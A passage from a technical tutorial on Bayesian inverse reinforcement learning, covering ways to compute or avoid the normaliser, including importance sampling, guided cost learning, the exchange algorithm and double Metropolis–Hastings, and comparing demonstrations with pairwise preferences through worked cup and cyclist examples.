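In general, let $Z_k(s)$ be the total score of all trajectories that start in state $s$ and have $k$ steps left. When no steps are left, $Z_0(s) = 1$. Every trajectory that begins with action $a$ contains the factor $\exp(\beta R(s,a))$, so if $a$ leads to state $s'_a$,

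$$Z_k(s) = \sum_a \exp(\beta R(s,a))\, Z_{k-1}(s'_a).$$

The learner computes the values for one remaining step, then two, and so on back to the start. On a 20-by-20 grid this takes 400 states × 4 actions × 35 steps, or 56,000 operations, instead of $10^{21}$. At $\beta = 1$, the logarithm of $Z_k(s)$ is the soft value from the action-level version of the model. The learner can also use these values to sample trajectories exactly from the model, by taking action $a$ with probability $\exp(\beta R(s,a))\,Z_{k-1}(s'_a)/Z_k(s)$ at each step.

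Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the recursion to random transitions by multiplying each term by the probability of the next state. To handle demonstrations of different lengths, they add a zero-reward waiting state where shorter trajectories stay until the longest one ends. This keeps the computing time proportional to the length of the longest demonstration rather than its square. They also found that the published algorithms of Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed, and that their own exact version learned rewards better. However, the simple trajectory-level model is still over-optimistic about chance even when the computation is exact.

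The recursion needs a list of states, which a robot arm doesn't have. Dividing each of seven joints into 20 positions gives 1.28 billion states. If each joint can turn either way or stay still, there are 2,187 actions, and a single step of the recursion has 2.8 trillion terms. The recursion also requires a model of where each action leads, so it can't be used when the transitions are unknown, as Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*.

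Rules that span several steps are also hard to handle. Ding and Xue (2022), in *X-MEN*, consider an agent that must spend at least half of its steps in a shaded area, which the learner can't check from the current state alone. Adding a step counter to the state would handle this one rule, but each further rule multiplies the number of states. Their method instead draws a permitted trajectory by adding random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining trajectories, until one is left. Averages over these draws stay within a fixed factor of the true averages. This is accurate enough to prove that the learned weights approach the best ones, up to an error that shrinks as the number of samples grows. In their navigation tests, every trajectory from the learned model obeyed the rules, while at least 60% of those from competing methods broke them. However, each draw requires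 many calls to a solver for problems that can be very hard.

### Sampling some of the alternatives

The simplest estimate draws $N$ trajectories uniformly at random from the choice set and averages their scores:

$$\hat{Z}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(\beta R(\xi_i, \theta)).$$

This estimates $Z(\theta)$ divided by the size of the choice set, and that size cancels in the posterior. The estimate is unbiased, but a single estimate can be far off.

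In the cup example, the learner can estimate $Z$ for the horizontal reward by drawing ten random angles. The standard deviation of this estimate is 54% of the true value at $\beta = 1$ and 137% at $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 5$ the scores are concentrated within a few degrees of horizontal, where ten random angles usually don't land, so the estimate is too low in about two-thirds of runs and much too high in some of the others.

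An estimate of $Z$ that is right on average also doesn't give a likelihood that is right on average, because the likelihood divides by $Z$. If an estimate is 50% too high half the time and 50% too low the other half, its reciprocal averages $(1/1.5 + 1/0.5)/2 = 1.33$ times the true value. More demonstrations make this worse, because the likelihood divides by $Z$ once for each. With ten demonstrations, an estimate of $Z$ that is 20% too low makes the likelihood about nine times its true value. This error tends to favour rewards whose good trajectories are hard to find by chance, because the learner usually underestimates their normalisers.

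For the cup at $\beta = 1$, an error in the normaliser does little damage. If the learner doubled the normaliser of the horizontal reward, it would still give that reward a probability of 0.91, compared with the exact 0.95. But uniform sampling rarely finds good long trajectories. If a good trajectory has ten waypoints and each must fall in the best tenth of its range, only about one uniform draw in ten billion will find one. Hoegerman and Losey add that the learner must know the space of possible trajectories before it can sample from it.

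### Sampling where the scores are high

Importance sampling draws trajectories from some other distribution $q$ that favours high scores, then corrects for the favouritism by dividing each score by $q(\xi)$:

$$Z(\theta) = \sum_\xi q(\xi)\,\frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi, \theta))}{q(\xi)} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim q}\!\left[\frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi, \theta))}{q(\xi)}\right].$$

If the learner draws ten cup angles with a density proportional to $e^{-4s}$, which favours angles near the horizontal, the standard deviation of its estimate for the horizontal reward at $\beta = 1$ falls from 54% under uniform sampling to 6%. If it draws angles that suit the vertical reward, with a density proportional to $e^{s}$, the standard deviation rises to 88%, so a badly chosen $q$ can be worse than sampling uniformly.

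The best choice of $q$ is the noisy-rational distribution for $\theta$, because every ratio inside the average then equals $Z(\theta)$ and a single sample is enough. But computing that distribution's probabilities requires $Z(\theta)$, so practical methods have to approach the distribution step by step.

Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Boularias, Kober and Peters introduced in 2011, uses importance sampling to learn without knowing the transitions. The saving comes from a cancellation. If a robot follows a policy $\pi$, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the action probabilities, $\pi(\xi)$, and the probability of the chance events, $p(\xi)$. The simple trajectory-level model also multiplies each score by $p(\xi)$, so this factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weight. What remains is

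$$Z(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi, \theta))}{\pi(\xi)}\right],$$

which the learner can estimate by running the policy and recording what happens.

Snoswell and colleagues show that the relative entropy and maximum entropy methods assume different baseline behaviour. The relative entropy model multiplies each trajectory's score by its probability under a baseline policy, so the reward accounts only for departures from that policy. If the baseline sends most riders through the park, and the cyclist rides through it exactly as often, a reward of zero can account for her rides. The two methods agree when all trajectories have the same length and the baseline picks actions uniformly.

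Guided cost learning, from Finn, Levine and Abbeel in 2016, trains the sampler alongside the reward. It alternates between two steps:

1. Update the reward to make the demonstrations more probable, using trajectories from the current sampler to estimate $Z$.
2. Update the sampler to bring it closer to the noisy-rational distribution under the new reward.

The second step maximises the sampler's average reward plus its entropy. To see why this helps, take the logarithm of the importance-sampling formula. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so for any sampler $q$ with entropy $H(q)$,

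$$\log Z(\theta) \;\geq\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim q}[R(\xi, \theta)] + H(q),$$

and the two sides are equal when $q$ is the noisy-rational distribution. For the cyclist's three routes, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the left-hand side is $\log 11.11 = 2.41$. The right-hand side depends on the sampler:

| Sampler | Average reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the park | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
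| Each route equally often | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| Noisy-rational | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 |

A sampler that only maximised reward would settle on the park route and underestimate $Z$ by ignoring the other routes. The entropy term keeps its samples spread across all the routes.

The estimate is still wrong if the sampler misses a group of high-scoring trajectories. To address this, Finn and colleagues mix the demonstrations in with the samples, since the learned reward scores them highly. If half of the trajectories come from each source, the denominator of the importance weight becomes $\tfrac12\tilde{p}(\xi) + \tfrac12 q(\xi)$, where $\tilde{p}$ is a rough estimate of the demonstrations' density at $\xi$. If $\tilde{p}$ is the learner's current model, $\exp(\beta R)/Z$, no weight can exceed $2Z$, which prevents a single rare trajectory from dominating the average.

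Guided cost learning scales to neural-network rewards and unknown transitions, but it returns a single reward rather than a posterior. MCMC over rewards would need a well-fitted sampler for every reward it visits, and training each sampler can take as much computation as solving the forward problem.

### The link to adversarial training

The alternation in guided cost learning resembles the training of a generative adversarial network, a pair of models trained against each other. The generator produces imitations of real examples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given example is real. The discriminator learns to tell real examples from imitations, while the generator learns to produce imitations that the discriminator misclassifies.

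Finn and colleagues prove that the resemblance is exact for a particular kind of discriminator. The generator is the sampler $q$, the real examples are the demonstrations, and the discriminator computes

$$D(\xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi, \theta))/Z}{\exp(\beta R(\xi, \theta))/Z + q(\xi)},$$

where it learns both $\theta$ and $Z$ as free parameters. If the reward model gives a park ride a probability of 0.67 and the sampler produces one with a probability of 0.10, the discriminator puts the chance that a park ride came from the cyclist at $0.67/0.77 = 0.87$.

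Nobody tells the discriminator what $Z$ is, yet training leads it to a sensible value. Its loss is the average of $-\log D$ over demonstrations plus the average of $-\log(1 - D)$ over samples. Setting the derivative with respect to $\log Z$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}[1 - D] = \mathbb{E}_{q}[D].$$

So the averages of $D$ over the demonstrations and over the samples add up to 1, and its average over an equal mixture of the two is $\tfrac12$. Writing out $D$ and rearranging,

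$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixture}}\!\left[\frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi, \theta))}{\tfrac12 \exp(\beta R(\xi, \theta))/Z + \tfrac12 q(\xi)}\right],$$

which is the importance-sampling estimate with demonstrations mixed in. At this value of $Z$, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to $\theta$ is also the gradient that guided cost learning uses, and the generator's loss is the negative of the sampler's average reward plus entropy.

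The proof shows why adversarial imitation methods can recover a reward and where they depend on the sampler. If the sampler never visits some region, the discriminator can assign it a high reward by mistake. The next sampler is then rewarded for going there, and its visits supply the missing alternatives. The method therefore relies on the sampler finding such errors before training ends.

### Putting the maximum in place of the sum

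Some robotics methods replace the normaliser with its largest term, $Z_{\max}(\theta) = \exp(\beta \max_\xi R(\xi, \theta))$. An optimiser can often find the best trajectory for a given reward even in a continuous space, so this is convenient. The usual justification is the Laplace approximation, which treats the reward near its peak as a downward-curving parabola. If $d$ numbers describe a trajectory and the matrix $H(\theta)$ measures how sharply the reward falls away from the best one, $\xi^*$, then

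$$Z(\theta) \approx \exp(\beta R(\xi^*, \theta)) \left(\frac{2\pi}{\beta}\right)^{d/2} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det H(\theta)}}.$$

The second factor is the same for all rewards, so it cancels. The third is the width of the peak, which the maximum leaves out. It cancels only if the peak is equally wide for every candidate reward.

In the cup example, the peaks lie at the ends of the range, so their widths depend on the slope there, which is five times as steep for the horizontal reward as for the vertical. Replacing $Z$ with the maximum gives the horizontal reward a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-\pi/2}) = 0.83$ instead of 0.95. This is the same result as removing the constant −5 and leaving out $Z$, because dividing by the maximum removes any constant shift but doesn't correct for the difference in steepness. Multiplying each maximum by its width, $1/5$ for the horizontal reward and 1 for the vertical,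 gives 0.96.

Hoegerman and Losey state that the error from using the maximum vanishes as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Their proof treats the alternatives as a fixed, finite set of samples, where the best trajectory eventually outweighs all the others combined. On a continuous range, the factor of 5 between the two peaks remains however large $\beta$ becomes. For a cup held at 15 degrees, which falls equally short of the best angle under both rewards, the maximum always gives 0.50, while the exact answer approaches 0.83. Their conclusion still holds for nearly every other angle, because the difference in shortfall, multiplied by $\beta$, eventually outweighs the factor of 5. In their calculations on this example, using ten uniform samples was more accurate than using the maximum at low $\beta$ and less accurate at high $\beta$.

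The maximum has a second weakness when the size of the reward is also unknown. Under the all-zero reward every trajectory is a best trajectory, so every demonstration gets the highest possible score of 1. Over ten evenings the cyclist rode 13 km on car-free paths, and she would have ridden 20 km on them if she had always taken the park. With a weight of $\theta$ on those kilometres and $\beta = 1$, the maximum gives a log-likelihood of $13\theta - 20\theta = -7\theta$ for positive weights and $13\theta$ for negative ones, so the best weight is 0. The full normaliser gives 0.47, because the zero reward predicts any particular route poorly when the sum includes every trajectory. A learner that uses the maximum has to fix the size of the weights in advance.

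### Building the normaliser from a few good alternatives

A compromise is to include a small number of well-chosen trajectories. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) proposes MO-IRL, whose normaliser contains the demonstration and a few trajectories that the learner generates. In each round, an optimal-control solver finds the best trajectory under the current reward weights. The learner adds this trajectory to the set and looks for a change in the weights that makes the demonstration more probable relative to it. It accepts the change only if the solver's next trajectory comes closer to the demonstration in features or cost.

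The solver supplies alternatives that random variations on the demonstration would miss. In a simulation of a seven-joint arm reaching around four boxes, the first learned reward sent the arm straight at the goal and through the boxes. This trajectory gave the learner an example of what the demonstrator had avoided. MO-IRL needed 14 trajectories in total and took 22 seconds. Of two earlier methods that start from noisy copies of the demonstration, one needed 20 trajectories and 100 seconds, and the other needed 55 trajectories and 51 seconds. Under the true cost function, MO-IRL's motion was 14% worse than the optimal one and the 55-trajectory method's was 18% worse, while the 20-trajectory method left the arm almost still. All the demonstrations came from a solver with known weights, so the tests don't include human error.

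In these runs, the learner kept only the latest alternative at each round, so its normaliser had two terms. A sum this small can guide a search towards good weights, but it gives little information about how probable the demonstration is among everything the person could have done. Mehrdad and colleagues acknowledge that trajectories outside the set may be more probable than the demonstration, and they call this a general problem of sample-based methods. Their acceptance test is meant to limit this problem. Without it or the penalty on large changes, the learned motion often collided with obstacles or missed the target.

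For the horizontal demonstration of the cup at $\beta = 1$, the approximations compare as follows:

| What the learner divides by | Probability of the true reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 |
| The largest score | 0.83 |
| The scores of the horizontal and vertical cups | 0.85 |
| The largest score times the width of the peak | 0.96 |
| The exact normaliser | 0.95 |

### Cancelling the normaliser by swapping data

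Even a good estimate of $Z$ causes trouble for a sampler, because errors in the acceptance ratio generally change the distribution it converges to. Statisticians faced the same difficulty in models of images and networks. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay coined the term "doubly-intractable" for such posteriors in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012, first published in 2006). The term is "doubly" because ordinary MCMC would already need infinitely many steps to be exact, and here each step also requires a sum that nobody can compute.

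Their solution, the exchange algorithm, never evaluates the sum. Applied to rewards, each step goes as follows:

1. Propose a new reward $\theta'$ near the current one, $\theta$.
2. Draw an auxiliary data set, which is $K$ imaginary demonstrations $\tilde{\xi}_1, \dots, \tilde{\xi}_K$ from the noisy-rational model with reward $\theta'$.
3. Compare two stories about who produced what. In the first, a person with reward $\theta$ gave the real demonstrations and one with $\theta'$ gave the imaginary ones. In the second, they swap.
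4. Move to $\theta'$ with a probability equal to the ratio of the second story's probability to the first's, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1.

With a symmetric proposal, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(\theta')}{P(\theta)} \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_i, \theta'))/Z(\theta')}{\exp(\beta R(\xi_i, \theta))/Z(\theta)} \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tilde{\xi}_i, \theta))/Z(\theta)}{\exp(\beta R(\tilde{\xi}_i, \theta'))/Z(\theta')}.$$

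The real demonstrations contribute $(Z(\theta)/Z(\theta'))^K$ and the imaginary ones contribute $(Z(\theta')/Z(\theta))^K$, so all the normalisers cancel, leaving only rewards and priors, which the learner can compute.

The imaginary demonstrations in effect estimate the missing ratio. Averaging over draws from $\theta'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tilde{\xi}, \theta))}{\exp(\beta R(\tilde{\xi}, \theta'))}\right] = \sum_{\tilde{\xi}} \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tilde{\xi}, \theta'))}{Z(\theta')} \cdot \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tilde{\xi}, \theta))}{\exp(\beta R(\tilde{\xi}, \theta'))} = \frac{Z(\theta)}{Z(\theta')}.$$

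This sampler is exact, although plugging an unbiased estimate into an acceptance rule doesn't usually give a correct one. Once the walk has reached the posterior, the rate at which it moves from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ with a particular auxiliary data set $\tilde{D}$ is proportional to the smaller of $P(\theta)P(D \mid \theta)P(\tilde{D} \mid \theta')$ and $P(\theta')P(D \mid \theta')P(\tilde{D} \mid \theta)$. Exchanging $\theta$ and $\theta'$ only swaps these two products, so the flow is equal in both directions and the walk leaves the posterior unchanged.

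For the cyclist's ten evenings, suppose the walk again proposes raising the weight on car-free kilometres from 0.47 to 1, with a flat prior. With exact normalisers, the walk accepts this move with probability 0.46. The exchange algorithm instead simulates ten rides by someone with a weight of 1 and adds up their car-free kilometres, $T$. The acceptance ratio reduces to $\exp(0.53 \times (13 - T))$, where 13 km is the real cyclist's total. If the simulated total is 13 km or less, the walk moves. Above 13 km, the probability of moving falls as $T$ grows, and at 16 km, which is about average for a weight of 1, it is 0.20.

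Averaged over all possible simulated rides, the walk accepts the move 34% of the time. It accepts the reverse move, from 1 to 0.47, 74% of the time, though it would always accept it with exact normalisers. The random draws slow the walk by making both figures lower than the exact ones, but their ratio is $0.34/0.74 = 0.46$, so the walk still spends the right proportion of its time at each weight.

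*A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017) describes a refinement that averages the ratio over several auxiliary data sets at each step. This reduces the noise, but the swapping argument no longer guarantees an exact result when the number of data sets is finite and greater than one. According to *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014), the basic algorithm may also explore the posterior slowly in some applications.

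### When exact draws are not available

The exchange algorithm requires an exact draw from the noisy-rational model with reward $\theta'$. The backward recursion supplies one in a small known world, but in such a world the learner could just compute $Z$. Murray and colleagues note that exact sampling is possible for some large models in statistics. They do not withdraw their earlier conjecture that no practical MCMC method gives correct results for all models of the kind they study.

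*Evidence and Bayes factor estimation for Gibbs random fields* (2013) describes a pragmatic alternative, which is to take the final state of a long MCMC run as an approximate draw. The double Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which Liang introduced in 2010, does this by placing one random walk inside another. The outer walk moves through rewards. Each time it proposes $\theta'$, an inner walk moves through trajectories with the reward fixed at $\theta'$. Hoegerman and Losey, who brought the method to reward learning, start the inner walk at one of the person's demonstrations. Each inner step proposes a nearby trajectory and accepts it by the usual rule, with the ratio $\exp(\beta[R(\xi_{\text{new}}, \theta') - R(\xi_{\text{old}}, \theta')])$. Since both trajectories use the same reward, $Z(\theta')$ cancels here too.

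The sampler's accuracy depends on the length of the inner walk. If the inner walk takes no steps, each imaginary demonstration is identical to the real one. All the reward terms in the exchange ratio then cancel along with the normalisers, leaving only $P(\theta')/P(\theta)$, and the sampler returns the prior, as if the person had given no demonstrations. An inner walk that is too short gives a result between the prior and the true posterior. Lengthening the outer walk alone doesn't correct this, so a learner has to lengthen both to approach the true posterior. The method also needs a model of the environment to predict where each proposed trajectory leads. On the cup example, Hoegerman and Losey found that it took about 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of outer steps.

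### One imaginary demonstration or several

Hoegerman and Losey's printed algorithm differs from the exact exchange algorithm only in that it draws a single auxiliary trajectory and uses it $K$ times when the person gives $K$ separate demonstrations. The powers of $Z$ still cancel, since each copy contributes one factor. But $K$ copies of one trajectory can't include different choices, as $K$ real demonstrations usually do. They are therefore not a random sample of $K$ demonstrations, and the detailed-balance argument fails for $K > 1$.

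The cyclist's rides give a sense of the error. Suppose the walk moves only between weights of 0.47 and 1 and starts with no preference for either. Assume that the auxiliary trajectories are exact draws, so that the only approximation is the reuse. The table gives the probability each method assigns to the weight of 1:

| Real rides | Car-free kilometres | $K$ auxiliary rides (exact) | One ride used $K$ times |
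|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 46% | 45% |
| 10 | 13 | 32% | 39% |
| 100 | 130 | 0.04% | 40% |

With three rides, the shortcut makes almost no difference. With a hundred, the exact method has nearly ruled out the higher weight, but the shortcut's estimate no longer improves with more rides. The simulated rider takes the same route on all hundred evenings. In a third of the draws for a weight of 1, that route is the canal or the road, which has fewer car-free kilometres than the real average of 1.3. In those draws the walk always moves to the higher weight, however much evidence there is against it. Drawing $K$ auxiliary trajectories fixes this but requires more inner walks.

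The problem shouldn't arise in Hoegerman and Losey's other version of the method, which is for a person who makes a series of corrections that build on one another. That version treats the whole series as one choice, so the normaliser ranges over possible series and appears only once. The exchange algorithm then needs only one auxiliary series.

### Tests with simulated and human teachers

Hoegerman and Losey compared double Metropolis–Hastings with uniform sampling, with the maximum and with ignoring the normaliser. They first used three simulated tasks in which a robot had to push a box, close a door, or pour coffee at a given place. The reward in each task traded off two features, such as how far the box moved and how far the arm travelled. For every task they simulated 100 people at $\beta = 5$ and at $\beta = 25$, because people acted almost at random below 5 and always chose the best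 trajectory above 25. Each simulated person gave three demonstrations, and the researchers measured the distance between the true weights and the learner's average estimate.

Ignoring the normaliser gave the largest errors in every task, and double Metropolis–Hastings gave the smallest at both levels of $\beta$. On the box-pushing task at $\beta = 5$, the reported test statistics imply that double Metropolis–Hastings had an average advantage of 0.78 standard deviations over ignoring $Z$, 0.37 over the maximum and 0.30 over sampling. More of the benefit therefore came from accounting for the normaliser at all than from using the better method to do so.

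Reusing one auxiliary trajectory probably did little harm with three demonstrations. The tests might not have revealed any harm, though, because they scored only the average estimate, which can be accurate even when the posterior around it is too wide. The simulated people also followed the same noisy-rational formula that the learner assumed.

In the second test, ten people physically corrected a real robot arm. The tasks were pushing a box, pressing a button while avoiding an obstacle, and offering someone coffee before moving away. Each task had three objectives, and for each objective participants watched the ideal motion and then tried to teach it. Every method ran in two versions, one treating the corrections as separate choices and the other as a connected series. The connected version had lower errors, apparently because people often used a correction to repair the previous one. The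 paper reports this difference as significant at $p < 0.001$, but its printed test statistic, $F(1, 29) = 10.1$, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0035.

Among the connected versions, double Metropolis–Hastings recovered the weights more accurately than each alternative, and the motions it learned were closer to the intended ones. This is better evidence than the simulations, because real corrections may not follow the model. But there were only ten participants, and eight of them had worked with robots before. They were also reproducing an objective they had just been shown, which made the error measurable but meant the study didn't test teachers whose own goal is vague or changes along the way.

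## How pairwise comparisons differ from demonstrations

A demonstrator usually chooses from a set of trajectories too large to sum over, so the learner needs the approximations of the previous section. It can avoid the large sum by showing a person two trajectories and asking which is better. The answer, called a pairwise comparison, follows the same choice formula as a demonstration, but the normaliser has only two terms. The smaller choice set also changes what the learner can find out about the reward, and how quickly.

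### One formula, two choice sets

Jeon and colleagues set out a general framework, reward-rational choice, for treating anything a person does as evidence about a reward. Besides the choice set, the learner has to specify a grounding function, which maps each option to a trajectory, or to a distribution over trajectories, because only trajectories have rewards. The noisy-rational formula then applies to each option's average reward. The framework covers many kinds of feedback:

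| What the person does | What she could have done instead | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a trajectory | Demonstrate any other trajectory | That trajectory |
| Picks one of two shown trajectories | Pick the other one | That trajectory |
| Switches a robot off | Let it carry on | The robot's motion so far, followed by standing still |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Push it by a different amount | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
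| Gives an instruction | Give any other instruction | All trajectories that fit the instruction, equally weighted |

The unchosen options matter in every row. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Even the kind of feedback can be evidence, because a person who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead.

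For demonstrations and comparisons, each option stands for itself, so the only difference is the choice set. If a person sees trajectories $A$ and $B$, she prefers $A$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(A, \theta))}{\exp(\beta R(A, \theta)) + \exp(\beta R(B, \theta))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[R(A, \theta) - R(B, \theta)])}.$$

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by the numerator. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired judgements. Only the difference between the two rewards remains. The same division works for a demonstration, but leaves one term for every unchosen trajectory:

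$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{\xi' \neq \xi} \exp(-\beta\,[R(\xi, \theta) - R(\xi', \theta)])}.$$

The normaliser of a comparison still depends on $\theta$, so a learner can't leave it out, but it takes little compute. In the cup example, dividing by the scores of the horizontal and vertical cups gave the true reward a probability of 0.85, a rough approximation to the exact 0.95 for a demonstration. If the robot had instead shown the teacher those two cups and asked her to pick one, 0.85 would have been exact.

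### What one choice reveals

Suppose the onlooker is unsure which of two rewards the cyclist has. The "green" reward assigns 2 to the park, 1 to the canal and 0 to the road, as before. The "direct" reward assigns them 2, 1 and 3, so a cyclist with this reward likes the road best. The onlooker initially considers the two rewards equally likely, and $\beta = 1$.

| Evidence | Probability under "green" | Probability under "direct" | Posterior for "green" |
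|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the park to the canal | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| She demonstrates the park | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| She prefers the park to the road | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

Preferring the park to the canal is no evidence either way, because both rewards put the park ahead by 1. The demonstration is evidence for "green", even though nobody mentioned the road, because a rider with the "direct" reward would probably have taken the road. The normaliser accounts for this through the road's large term, $e^3 = 20.1$. If the road was closed, the ride is no more informative than the preference for the park over the canal, so a wrong implicit choice set can mislead a learner.

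Asking about the park and the road directly gives slightly stronger evidence than the demonstration because it leaves out the canal, which adds 2.7 to both normalisers and brings their ratio closer to 1. But to ask this question, the onlooker must already suspect that the road matters. The useful pair is easy to find among three routes, but with millions of trajectories the learner has to search for it, and a demonstrator does much of this searching herself.

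Treating a demonstration as a set of comparisons, in which the shown trajectory beats every other one, is correct for a perfect chooser, who takes the park only if it is at least as good as both the canal and the road. For a noisy chooser, it overstates the evidence. Multiplying the probabilities of the two comparisons gives $0.73 \times 0.88 = 0.64$ for "green" and $0.73 \times 0.27 = 0.20$ for "direct", which makes the posterior for "green" 0.77 instead of 0.73. The difference arises because, in the random utility model, one overly favourable impression of the park on a single evening can make it beat both rivals, whereas a chooser who answers two separate questions has two chances to form a more accurate impression.

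When the reward is a weighted sum of features, an error-free preference for $A$ over $B$ means that $\theta \cdot (f_A - f_B) \geq 0$, which rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal on the far side of a rug. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, the comparison rules out the rewards that favour walking on the rug. This comparison gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out the rewards under which reaching the goal is bad, since the demonstrator could have gone somewhere else.

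### How much a question can teach

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in a noiseless answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit. A demonstration chosen from $n$ possible trajectories can provide up to $\log_2 n$ bits. For the $4^{35}$ action sequences in the earlier example, this limit is 70 bits, though noise and the learner's prior knowledge keep the actual figure far lower.

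Suppose there are eight routes and eight candidate rewards, each assigning 1 to a different route and 0 to the rest. If the rider is nearly perfect, one demonstration identifies her reward, which takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A comparison between two routes provides a quarter of a bit on average, because six of the eight rewards assign 0 to both.

To choose a good question, a learner can calculate the information it expects from the answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write this quantity as

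$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,[H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)],$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew her reward, which is the part due to her own noise. With the "green" and "direct" rewards equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the figures are:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Part due to her noise | Information |
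|---|---|---|---|
| Park or the identical park? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Park or canal? | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Park or road? | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Which route would you demonstrate? | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.28 |

The top row shows the problem with choosing questions by the first term alone. Volume removal, an earlier strategy for choosing comparisons, favours questions whose answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical trajectories always ranks among its best questions. In practice, it also produces nearly identical pairs. Suppose a passenger's preferred merging speed is known only to be between 20 and 30 mph. The car might ask whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph. Her answer would halve the range if she could tell the two speeds apart, but she can't.

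Maximising information avoids such questions because it subtracts the noise in the person's answers. In user studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm, participants found its questions easier to answer than those from volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also tested an "about equal" option. At their setting for how large a difference people notice, the model predicts this answer 46% of the time when the two rewards are equal. In simulations, the option reduced the number of wrong answers with both strategies. It also raises the most information an answer can give from one bit to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

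A demonstration's large choice set is an advantage only if the person chooses well from it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) calculated how much information the best available question of each type provides about the reward in simulated grids, using the same $\beta$ for demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations provided more when $\beta$ was high, and comparisons provided more when it was low. Their explanation is that many options in a typical choice set reveal little about the reward. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of these, but a learner can leave them out of a comparison.

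The cyclist's case shows the same effect. If we add 20 routes that both rewards score at 0, then at $\beta = 1$ a rider with the "green" reward takes one of them 64% of the time, and the expected information from a demonstration falls from 0.28 to 0.17 bits. The question about the park and the road still provides 0.30 bits.

### Sampling rewards without planning

For demonstrations, each step of the MCMC walk requires new Q-values or a new estimate of a large sum. For comparisons, the learner needs only the total rewards of the trajectories that the person saw. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, build on this in a method called Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. The input is a set of recorded trajectories and a list of pairs $(i, j)$ in which trajectory $j$ is better than trajectory $i$. With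 a reward that is linear in the features, the likelihood is

$$P(\text{labels} \mid \theta) = \prod_{(i,j)} \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta \cdot f_j)}{\exp(\beta\,\theta \cdot f_i) + \exp(\beta\,\theta \cdot f_j)}.$$

The feature totals $f_i$ don't depend on $\theta$, so the learner computes them once. After that, it needs neither a planner nor a model of the environment to evaluate a proposed reward.

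For video games, the features have to come from raw images. Bayesian REX first trains a neural network on the comparisons and on tasks that need no knowledge of the reward, such as predicting which action connects two frames or how far apart in time they are. It then freezes the network, uses 64 of its internal outputs as features, and samples only the weights on those features. With 12 recordings, scoring a proposed reward takes $12 \times 64 = 768$ multiplications.

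Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, using 66 labels, one for each pair of the 12 recordings. They report that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample, because it would have to train a new game-playing agent for each candidate reward. This comparison is now partly out of date, because QVIRL, the variational method from 2026, learns a posterior from demonstrations of Pong and Space Invaders without training an agent for each candidate.

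To test the rewards, the researchers trained agents on the posterior mean and measured their actual game scores, which were hidden from the learner. The table compares these agents with T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward to the same kind of comparisons, and with GAIL, an adversarial method that imitates the demonstrator's behaviour.

| Game | Best recording | Bayesian REX | T-REX | GAIL |
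|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

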